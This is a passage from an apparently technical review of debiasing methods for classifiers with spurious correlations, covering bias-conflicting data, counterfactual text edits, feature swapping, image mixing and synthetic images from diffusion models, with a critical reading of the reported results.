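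Active learning needs a reliable person to label each batch, because a model's predictions are often uncertain for images that are blurred, ambiguous or hard to label correctly. It also needs conflicting examples in the unlabelled set. The Waterbirds training set has only 240, so active learning can find them sooner but cannot provide more.

Tamkin and colleagues compared active learning with random selection followed by ordinary training, without upsampling. Repeating the 16 or so bias-conflicting images in a random sample of 320 might have narrowed the 11-point gap.

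## Whether the number or the variety of examples matters

Conflicting examples are expensive to find, so a developer needs to know which ones to look for. Advice to collect "diverse" examples doesn't settle this, because diversity can mean at least three things:

- the number of distinct examples in the pool
- coverage of the intrinsic attribute, such as how many handwritten shapes of each digit the pool contains
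- coverage of the bias attribute, such as how many colours each digit appears in

In the 2021 experiment by Lee and colleagues, the larger pool had more images and more shapes, but both pools probably included nearly all 90 mismatched digit-colour pairs. Two pools of the same size can also differ in how many shapes and pairs they cover, as in this invented example.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
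| Distinct images | 500 | 500 |
| Handwritten shapes | 500 (50 per digit) | 100 (10 per digit) |
| Mismatched pairs of digit and colour | 10 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

In pool A, every image shows a different handwritten shape, but each digit has only one unusual colour. The zeros all have the usual colour of 1, the ones have the usual colour of 2, and so on. In pool B, each of the 100 handwritten shapes appears in five unusual colours, chosen so that every digit appears in all nine unusual colours.

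Pool A has more shapes of each digit than pool B, but upsampling it cannot remove the link between colour and digit. If half of each batch comes from pool A, each colour appears on only two digits. Raising the share to 90% creates a new shortcut, because 90% of the images in each colour then show a single digit, different from the usual one. Pool B covers all the mismatched pairs, so a 90% share removes the link, as explained earlier. A network might memorise pool B's ten shapes per digit, but the aligned images contain thousands more.

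### Coverage with a fixed number of images

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, varied how many category-viewpoint combinations the training images covered while keeping the number of images constant. They trained networks from scratch to identify both an object and the viewpoint, which in the digit datasets meant the digit's position or size. For each dataset, they arranged the combinations in a square grid and held out one from every row and column for testing. They then trained separate networks on larger and larger shares of the remaining combinations.

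| Dataset | Combinations | Held out | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-Cars (rendered street scenes) | 5 car models × 5 angles = 25 | 5 | 3,400 |
| iLab-2M (photographs of toy vehicles) | 6 vehicles × 6 angles = 36 | 6 | 70,000 |
| MNIST-Position | 9 digits × 9 positions = 81 | 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 digits × 9 sizes = 81 | 9 | 54,000 |

Greater coverage meant fewer images of each combination. On iLab-2M, a training set that covered half the grid had about 3,900 images of each of 18 combinations, while one that used all 30 available combinations would have about 2,300 of each. Accuracy on unseen combinations still rose substantially with coverage on all four datasets. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat, and Madan and colleagues attribute this drop to the greater variety within each category.

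The training sets were enlarged until accuracy on the unseen combinations stopped improving, which happened at 3,400 images on Biased-Cars. At that size, new combinations still helped, although more images of the same kind did not. The plateau might come later at other levels of coverage, however, and coverage could not make up for a very small dataset. On UIUC 3D, a set of object photographs, accuracy on unseen combinations was low with 1,700 training images and stayed low even with about 4,500 images that covered 56 of the 64 combinations.

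Madan and colleagues tested whether new combinations help only because some of them resemble the test images. They started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

Their design does not separate the effect of coverage from that of the shortcut's strength. With half the iLab-2M grid, each viewpoint occurs with three of the six vehicles, so guessing the vehicle from the viewpoint alone would be right a third of the time. With all 30 available combinations, it would be right a fifth of the time, close to the one in six expected from random guessing. Greater coverage may therefore have helped partly by making the viewpoint less predictive of the vehicle.

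The researchers also looked inside the networks for units that respond to one category from every viewpoint. They scored each such unit by

√(S · I),

where S measures how much more strongly the unit responds to its preferred category than to the others, and I is one minus the range of its average response to that category across viewpoints. The typical score rose with coverage, as did accuracy on unseen combinations. This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is a correlation.

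### Differences between training environments

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, from 2026, measures diversity between training environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions. For coloured digits, one environment might link colour and digit strongly and another weakly. The paper defines diversity as

γ = √( E[ max_j (max_e μ_{e,j}(x) − min_e μ_{e,j}(x))² ] ),

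where μ_{e,j}(x) is the average value of spurious feature j in environment e among examples with core features x, and E is the average over x. If the environments differ only by fixed shifts in the spurious features, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average of any one feature.

So γ does not count images, shapes or colours. If the colour link is the same in every environment, γ is zero however varied the digits are. In the paper's main model, where environments differ only in how the spurious features depend on the label, no amount of data can then identify the core features by their stability. When γ is above zero, and under further conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

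k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and |E| the number of environments. Doubling γ therefore reduces the required sample as much as having four times as many environments.

The paper's synthetic test changed one factor at a time. Recovery is the share of the selected features that were truly core.

| Change | Recovery before | Recovery after |
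|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sample size from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The gains from γ and from sample size are not comparable, although the gain from γ looks much larger. The default setting had 4 core features out of 20, so a random choice would score 0.20. The test of γ started at this chance level, while the test of sample size started at 0.70 and could add at most 0.30. The formula also implies that raising γ sixfold cuts the required sample by a factor of 36, whereas the test of sample size raised the sample only tenfold. Raising γ from 0.1 to about 0.32 would match that tenfold increase.

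Even that match would only be a rough guide, because the formula's conditions require at least 17 environments when there are 16 spurious dimensions, and the default setting had four. In practice, ten times as many examples means ten times as much labelling, while a more varied environment might require data from a new hospital or country, or might not exist.

The same paper reports gains from diversity on familiar benchmarks. On coloured digits, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% with ordinary training. With invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across environments, it rose from 61% to 84%. Ordinary training does not use the environments, so its similar gain may have come from a weaker overall link between colour and label. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy also rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA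 and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. For these datasets, "high diversity" means that the researchers removed the shared bias, so the gains are better evidence that reducing bias helps than that variety helps at a fixed level of bias.

### Edited text and the range of edits

In text classification, people can create conflicting examples by editing existing ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked online workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, which has the same three labels as MultiNLI, to fit each of the other two labels. The SNLI sample included 1,750 training pairs.

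Suppose most reviews mentioning a certain actor are negative. A worker who turns one of them into a positive review will probably keep the actor's name, creating a conflicting example. Each edit also creates a conflicting example for every other word it leaves unchanged, so the workers can weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified. How well the edits cover the intrinsic attribute depends on which words the workers change.

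In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a linear model to explain how narrow edits can do harm. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature's average is y times a constant. A worker flips the label and one set of core features and leaves the rest unchanged. In the edited copy, each unchanged feature has the opposite relation to the label, so its correlation with the label across both copies is zero. This is the intended result for spurious features, but it also happens to any core features the worker did not edit.

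Let a be the share of the core features' squared strength that belongs to the edited ones, and suppose the core and spurious features are equally strong. Working through these equations gives a mean squared difference from the ideal model's output of 1/6 without edits and

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with them. By this calculation, the edits do harm when a is below one half. Joshi and He state a higher threshold of about 0.77, which would make harm more common. On either figure, edits that leave out most of the core signal are worse than none.

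They then tested the idea on the edited SNLI pairs. They sorted the edits into types, such as replacing single words ("lexical"), inserting words, or replacing short phrases. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either all originals or half originals and half edits of a single type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and tested it on each type of edit. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

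| Training examples | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on that type by 4.5 points and lowered it on the other five by 3 to 6 points. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase edits, the broadest type, did little harm and gave about the same average accuracy as training on unedited examples.

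The damage was smaller when edits made up less of the data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Negation edits raised accuracy on their own type by 10 points and lowered it on lexical and phrase edits by 2 to 3 points. Lexical edits raised accuracy on all five types tested.

Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions alone and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI, which the model had not seen in training, rose as they included more types.

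More edits of the existing kinds were much less useful. On SNLI, edited data beat the same amount of unedited data below about 2,000 examples but did worse above that. On BoolQ, more edits worsened results on a different question set. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the few types of edit in the data. The benefit also depended on pretraining. On MultiNLI, BERT reached 60.2% accuracy with edited SNLI data and 59.7% with unedited data, while RoBERTa reached 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data.

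Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) similarly found, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, that adding edited examples improved results on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the training set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data if editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one.

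Editing can also strengthen an existing shortcut. A worker who has to turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction can just add "not". Sentences with negation words were more often contradictions in the edited SNLI data than in the original data. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI pairs that had a negation word but were not contradictions. Accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data.

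Freer edits may avoid some of these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine-generated edits that did not have to be minimal gave better results than the workers' edits on most tests from other sources, but worse results when the test examples were also human edits.

Later evidence also favours a broad range of changes. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained models on MultiNLI with rewrites that kept the label but changed features such as style. On HANS, a test set where two sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other, ordinary training scored 59.0%. Using all 12 families of rewrites equally scored 64.7%, while three methods that selected among possible changes scored 62.3% to 62.8%.

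### Several shortcuts at once

An example that conflicts with one shortcut may agree with another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a city or country car (a sedan or a truck, for example) with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so, independently, does the object. The 8,000 images divide as follows:

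| Background | Object | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| unusual | usual | 4.75% | 380 |
| usual | unusual | 4.75% | 380 |
| unusual | unusual | 0.25% | 20 |

Suppose a developer knows only about the background bias and upsamples the 400 images with unusual backgrounds until they make up half of each batch. The background then no longer predicts the car, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time. If the developer instead collected 7,200 new images with unusual backgrounds and usual objects, the backgrounds would also be balanced, but the share of images in which the object matches the car would rise to 97.4%.

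Worst-group accuracy can hide this problem because it usually reflects only the images in which both features are unusual. Li and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix of groups when only the background is unusual, only the object is, or both are. They found that many debiasing methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on the other.

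Bias also occurs naturally in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Carton accuracy rose by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, which were meant to reduce its reliance on texture.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the 12-point difference amounts to six photographs. By another measure, the network trained on altered textures was less affected by the watermark. Its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, though it started lower, at 60.1%. Larger pretrained models were generally less affected, but every model in the main comparison gained at least 8 points on cartons.

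Alavi gives a mathematical account of why fixing one shortcut can harm some groups. In a simple linear model, a feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of training examples has the strength

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

With unlimited data, logistic regression classifies an example correctly if the combined strength of the core feature and the shortcuts that agree with the label is greater than the combined strength of the shortcuts that disagree. A shortcut that no longer predicts the label has a strength of zero.

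Suppose the background and object each agree with the label 95% of the time (s = 2.9) and the core feature agrees 90% of the time (s = 2.2). The table shows the totals for images in which the core feature agrees with the label.

| Image | Both links present | Object link removed | Both links removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only background unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
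| Only object unusual | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Removing the object link raises the lowest total but makes the classifier wrong on images where only the background is unusual, because the object no longer cancels out the misleading background. The analysis assumes edits that randomise the object, but in this model, collecting examples until the object was balanced would have the same effect, provided the background link stayed the same.

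Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark correlated with the label. Alavi edited every training image to randomise the background, the watermark or both. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

| Shortcut randomised | Only background unusual | Only watermark unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
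| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |

Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses were 4 to 6 points, much smaller than the gains in the worst group. Losses were larger in a test on small photographs of cats and dogs, to which Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border. When one shortcut became uninformative, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where that shortcut had matched the label but another active shortcut had not.

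Upsampling can also reduce one bias while worsening another. On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice removed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy was still 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

Having several shortcuts also makes the most useful examples rare. If an image has a 5% chance of conflicting with each of four independent shortcuts, it has a 1 in 160,000 chance of conflicting with all four. The cat and dog training set had 8,000 images, so it probably contained no such example to repeat. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% with Just Train Twice, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining, compared with 70.9% when edits randomised all four shortcuts.

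A developer may not need to break the link between every shortcut and the label. In Alavi's linear model, the classifier is right in every group once the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, so it is most efficient to start with the strongest shortcut. This requires knowing the shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that evaluations mainly check for known shortcuts, and that removing these can lead a model to use others. When Alavi increased the number of shortcuts on cats and dogs to eight and randomised only four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four were unusual.

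## Synthesising bias-conflicting examples from existing data

When conflicting examples are too rare to find, a developer can try to make them from existing data. The 1% version of Colored MNIST has about 49 conflicting images of each digit and about 5,450 aligned ones. The aligned images show the digit in many more shapes, but always in its usual colour. A method that could combine these shapes with other colours would give the conflicting examples the same variety without any newly collected images or labels.

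### Swapping features inside the network

Lee and colleagues built their 2021 method on this idea. It recombines features, the numbers that a network computes from an image, so it never produces a picture of a green 0. Training works as follows:

1. One encoder (a network that turns an image into a vector) computes an intrinsic vector z_i, and another computes a bias vector z_b. Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each receive both vectors, joined as z = [z_i; z_b].
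2. The bias classifier C_b trains with generalised cross-entropy, which favours easy examples. The intrinsic classifier C_i trains with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by the difficulty weight W from Learning from Failure.
3. Each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder.
4. After 10,000 iterations, the method starts to shuffle the bias vectors within each batch, so that each z_i is joined to the bias vector of another image. The result is called z_swap.

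The shuffled vectors add a swap loss,

W(z) · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

where CE and GCE are the two kinds of cross-entropy, y is the label of the image that supplied z_i, ỹ is the label of the image that supplied the bias vector, and λ is a setting. If the shape of a 0 is joined to the usual colour of 7, C_i has to answer 0 and C_b has to answer 7. After training, C_i makes the predictions.

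With ten equally common digits, about nine in ten shuffled bias vectors come from a different digit. A batch of 256 therefore yields about 230 conflicting combinations, compared with two or three real conflicting images. However, the swap loss as written gives each combination the weight W of the image that supplied the shape. Aligned images usually have a low weight, so their shapes keep that low weight even in conflicting combinations. This may limit how much these shapes contribute.

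The table compares the results with those of Learning from Failure, which uses the same weights but no swapping. The BFFHQ accuracy covers only bias-conflicting images.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 52.50 | 65.22 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 61.89 | 81.73 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 71.03 | 84.79 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 80.57 | 89.66 |
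| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 28.57 | 29.95 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 33.07 | 36.49 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 39.91 | 41.78 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50.27 | 51.13 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 62.20 | 63.87 |

Feature swapping did better in every row, but the gain was large only on coloured digits. On Nam and colleagues' two Corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, it added 0.5 to 3.2 points. ReBias, a 2020 method designed for biases in colour and texture, reached 87.40% on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, so knowing the type of bias in advance helped more there than swapping features without that knowledge.

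The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time, with 1% conflicting images in the first two datasets and 0.5% in BFFHQ. This comparison gives 52.31% for the full method on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but the main results give 36.49% for the same setting. The table uses the lower figure. The higher one exceeds the 51.13% that the method reached with five times as many conflicting images.

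| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.09 | 25.82 | 56.87 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03 | 27.73 | 59.40 |
| Two encoders, swapping from the start | 72.29 | 32.81 | 61.27 |
| Two encoders, swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73 | 36.49 | 63.87 |

Lee and colleagues say that swapping too early makes the results worse, because vectors that still mix shape and colour act as noise. Early swapping hurt results only on Colored MNIST, and the drop of 1.7 points was smaller than the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, early swapping helped and delaying it helped more. Most of the improvement on Colored MNIST came from the two encoders and the weighting, which added 21.9 points before any swapping, while delayed swapping added another 7.7.

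### Comparison with a larger pool

In the experiment that varied pool size and sampling rate, upsampling to half of each batch gave 67.19% on Colored MNIST with the 1% pool and 83.77% with the 5% pool. Feature swapping reached 81.73% using only the 1% dataset, which closes

(81.73 − 67.19) / (83.77 − 67.19) ≈ 88%

of the gap. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it reached 36.49%, between 33.08% and 46.99%, and so closed only about 25%.

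These percentages are rough because they combine figures from different tables and training procedures. Upsampling used the true bias labels, which feature swapping did not need. But two encoders without swapping would close 41% of the gap on Colored MNIST, so new combinations of shape and colour account for only about half of the 88%. Balanced upsampling also did better in the 2025 tests by Asaad and colleagues, reaching 84.36% with the same number of conflicting digits. A synthetic method can therefore look almost as good as collecting more data partly because it is compared with a weak form of upsampling.

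### When shape and bias do not separate

Swapping works only if the intrinsic vector contains little information about the bias attribute. If the intrinsic vector of a red 0 still encodes its colour, the combination remains partly bias-aligned whichever bias vector it receives. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult because conflicting examples are scarce and real attributes such as age and gender are closely entangled.

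When the bias vectors of trained networks were shuffled to test the separation, the accuracy of C_i fell from 76.08% to 71.40% on Colored MNIST and barely changed on the other datasets. This means that C_i makes little use of the bias vector. The test does not rule out colour information in the intrinsic vector, which the shuffle leaves unchanged.

The bias classifier's results are more worrying. It is meant to identify the bias attribute, and it was correct 98.07% of the time on Colored MNIST, but on BFFHQ it matched the person's gender only 49.00% of the time, no better than random guessing. The method still gained seven points over ordinary training on BFFHQ, but it is hard to attribute that gain to swapping gender because the network had not isolated gender.

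In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran feature swapping themselves on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. For all four pairs of label and bias attribute, feature swapping scored 4 to 8 points below ordinary training, and Learning from Failure scored 6 to 11 points below it. Both methods use the same weights, so the weighting may have caused much of the drop.

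### Mixing selected pairs of images

SelecMix avoids separating shape from bias. It builds on mixup, an existing technique that overlays two training images and blends their labels. Random mixup mostly combines aligned images, so SelecMix looks for one of two kinds of contradicting pair:

- images with the same label but dissimilar bias attributes, such as a red 0 and a green 0
- images with different labels but similar bias attributes, such as a red 0 and a red 7

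For each image x_i in a batch, the method finds the most strongly contradicting partner x_k and creates

λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_k,

where λ is random but never more than one half. The mixture takes the label of x_k alone. If x_i is a red 0 and x_k a red 7, the result is a clear red 7 with a faint red 0 over it, labelled 7. Because most images are aligned, a partner that contradicts x_i is probably conflicting.

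SelecMix compares bias attributes without bias labels by training a second network to place images with the same class label close together, with extra weight on pairs that are already close. This network learns the easy attribute first, so the distance between images mainly reflects their similarity in colour, corruption or gender.

SelecMix is partly a form of upsampling. In the 1% version of Colored MNIST, a random batch of 256 contains a conflicting image of a given digit about 20% of the time. If the second network always found those images, about a fifth of the mixtures would be built around a conflicting image, whereas conflicting images make up 0.9% of the original data. The conflicting image supplies three quarters of such a mixture on average, so most of the shape still comes from the original 491 conflicting images. Hwang and colleagues describe the method as adding aligned images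 to conflicting ones as noise, while implicitly giving the conflicting ones more weight.

The table shows their results with 1% conflicting images in the first two datasets and 0.5% in BFFHQ. Just Train Twice is the closest comparison to plain upsampling, although it has to detect the conflicting images first.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.51 | 26.10 | 56.20 |
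| Random mixup | 46.19 | 25.48 | 52.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.35 | 28.55 | 58.40 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.64 | 33.50 | 65.60 |
| Feature swapping | 80.20 | 33.80 | 61.60 |
| SelecMix | 83.55 | 41.87 | 71.60 |

SelecMix beat Just Train Twice by 13 to 21 points, even though Hwang and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice's repetition factor, searching values up to 100. Random mixup lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so choosing the right pairs is essential. True bias labels improved the choice of pairs only on BFFHQ, where they raised accuracy to 75.00%.

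In these tests, feature swapping was 1.6 points better than Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST, compared with 19.8 points in the 2021 paper. One reason may be that Hwang and colleagues report the best test accuracy at any point in training, which hides any later collapse. Their figure for Learning from Failure is almost 17 points higher than the 2021 figure. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two papers' figures for Learning from Failure differ by less than half a point, so comparing the papers is safer. There, SelecMix would close about 63% of the gap between upsampling the small pool and upsampling the large one, compared with 25% for feature swapping.

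SelecMix also assumes that the network learns the bias attribute first. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method could increase reliance on the bias if this assumption is false, and that their partly artificial datasets satisfy it by construction.

### Small datasets

*Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* mixes images in datasets of only a few thousand. It trains two networks as Learning from Failure does and flags the 5% or 10% of images in each batch with the highest difficulty weights as probably conflicting. It then blends each with a probably aligned image of the same class:

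hybrid = α · conflicting + (1 − α) · aligned.

α was 0.9 for Colored MNIST and 0.5 for the other datasets. Unlike the swap loss, this method computes a new weight for each hybrid, so a hybrid that still looks aligned gets a lower weight.

The table gives some of the results. "Second set" means Nam and colleagues' second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The numbers of conflicting images are approximate.

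| Dataset | Images | Conflicting | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3,000 | 30 | 39.47 | 43.66 | 42.34 | 48.92 |
| Colored MNIST | 3,000 | 150 | 58.74 | 68.83 | 67.42 | 74.61 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 5,000 | 50 | 25.03 | 25.33 | 24.68 | 31.69 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 5,000 | 250 | 30.84 | 32.15 | 33.16 | 41.23 |
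| BFFHQ | 2,000 | 100 | 59.86 | 59.20 | 59.13 | 63.86 |

Hybrids beat reweighting by about 5 to 9 points in these rows. The comparison is cleanest on Colored MNIST, because on the other datasets the hybrid method also had a pretraining stage in which the network learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated. The paper includes no plain upsampling, where flagged images are repeated without blending. This would have been a useful control, because with α at 0.9 a hybrid digit is nearly a copy of the flagged image.

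Some hybrids also combine two aligned images, because the method flags many aligned images as conflicting. When 1% of the images are conflicting and the method flags 5% of each batch, at least four in five flagged images are aligned.

Feature swapping did slightly worse than Learning from Failure on both Colored MNIST rows. With so few conflicting images, the encoders may never have learned to separate shape from colour. Consistent with this, feature swapping scored 51.02% on a set of 600 digits with 5% conflicting, compared with 42.34% on the 3,000 digits in the first row, though both sets contain about 30 conflicting images. The larger set had five times as many shapes to swap, but the extra aligned images strengthened the shortcut more than they helped. The other methods dropped by a similar 7 to 9 points.

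### Generating whole images

Image generators can produce complete pictures instead of blends or recombined vectors. Early methods changed the appearance of existing images. BiaSwap (2021), for example, trains an image translation model to create bias-conflicting examples. Hwang and colleagues describe such methods as hard to tune on real data. Most later work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

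A diffusion model trained only on a biased dataset is a poor source of bias-conflicting examples because it learns the bias too. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) investigates how such models amplify bias. *Diffusing DeBias* uses such a model to generate 1,000 bias-aligned images per class, then trains a classifier on these alone. Because this classifier never sees the real images, it cannot memorise the conflicting ones, so the real training images it gets wrong are probably conflicting.

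The classifier either supplied group labels for group DRO, derived from its worst mistakes, or served as the biased model in Learning from Failure. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and conflicting-only accuracy on BFFHQ.

| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.60 | 60.13 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.80 | 62.20 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.00 | 62.97 |
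| Learning from Failure with the synthetic-trained classifier | 91.56 | 70.93 |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | 90.81 | 74.67 |

On Waterbirds, both versions came close to the 91.40% that group DRO achieved with true labels. The gains may not all come from the synthetic images, since the classifier also had a different architecture, pretrained on ImageNet. The paper reports that the classifier distinguished aligned from conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If this is ordinary accuracy, labelling every image as aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. A 4% error rate on BFFHQ would mean about 770 mistakes in a dataset with 96 conflicting images. This may explain why keeping only the highest-loss mistakes raised accuracy from 71.40% to 74.67%.

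Diffusing DeBias makes better use of the existing pool but does not enlarge it, so the final network still has only 56 waterbirds on land to learn from. It also requires a lot of computation for a method that adds no conflicting images. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one GPU, even with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers warn that image quality may fall when the dataset is very small.

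A text-to-image model can supply variety that the dataset lacks, because it has already learned from an enormous collection of captioned images. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, use one called Stable Diffusion to replace the object in a photograph and keep its background:

1. Learn a new "word" for each class, such as waterbird, by adjusting its representation until the generator can reproduce training images of that class from it.
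2. Select the images on which an ordinarily trained classifier has the lowest loss, since these are probably aligned.
3. Use a segmentation model to outline the object.
4. Add noise inside the outline only, and let the generator fill it with the other class.
5. Discard poor results and retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

A landbird in a forest thus becomes a waterbird in the same forest. In Waterbirds, the 3,498 images of landbirds on land could supply thousands of land backgrounds for new waterbirds, compared with the 56 real images of waterbirds on land. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

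Their filter discards an edited image if the original classifier still assigns the old class a probability at least as high as its average for real images of that class. This removes failed edits, such as a landbird that has hardly changed. But a classifier that relies on the background may also classify a perfect new waterbird as a landbird because it is in a forest. The filter would then discard the kind of example most useful for debiasing the classifier.

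In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) find the image regions that a trained classifier wrongly attends to and generate new training images from those regions. Their method requires no group labels, and they report that it reduced the classifier's reliance on spurious features on three datasets.

### Generation artefacts as a new shortcut

Generated images can contain traces that a network detects more easily than people do, such as unusual textures or a dog's paw with too few toes. If most conflicting examples are synthetic, these traces can become another bias attribute.

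Suppose a developer adds generated images to Waterbirds until each of the four groups has 3,498.

| Background | Real landbirds | Real waterbirds | Synthetic landbirds | Synthetic waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 0 | 3,442 |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 3,314 | 2,441 |

The background alone no longer predicts the bird. But a network that can recognise synthetic images can follow the usual rule for real ones (land means landbird) and the opposite rule for synthetic ones. Together, these rules classify 81% of the training images correctly without using the bird. Every test image is real, so the network would classify all of them by the original background rule.

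Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no amount of added synthetic data can remove this kind of link. If a real dataset is biased, the label remains related to the pair formed by the bias attribute and the source of the image (real or synthetic), because adding synthetic images leaves the proportions among the real ones unchanged. The result matters in practice only if the network can distinguish real images from synthetic ones. Editing only the object, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues do, may leave fewer traces, but their method is meant to create only bias-conflicting images, so any remaining trace would signal that the usual rule is reversed.

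Qraitem and colleagues therefore train on the two sources in separate stages. They first train a network on a balanced set of synthetic images, which they generate with Stable Diffusion from prompts that name a class and a value of the bias attribute. They then fine-tune it on the real images. Neither stage mixes the two sources, so the network cannot use whether an image is real or synthetic to predict its label.

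They compared this order with several alternatives on SpuCo Animals, which contains big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds with typical backgrounds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on real images, averaged over several bias levels from 95% to 99.9% aligned.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2 |
| Real images plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.9 |
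| Real images plus enough synthetic ones to equalise the groups | 59.5 |
| Real images first, then balanced synthetic ones | 59.6 |
| Balanced synthetic images first, then real ones | 72.6 |

Every method of adding synthetic images helped, but training on them first helped most. The two mixed methods also did worse on synthetic test images than the two-stage method, and their networks placed real and synthetic images in separate clusters. Both findings are consistent with the networks using whether an image was real or synthetic as a shortcut.

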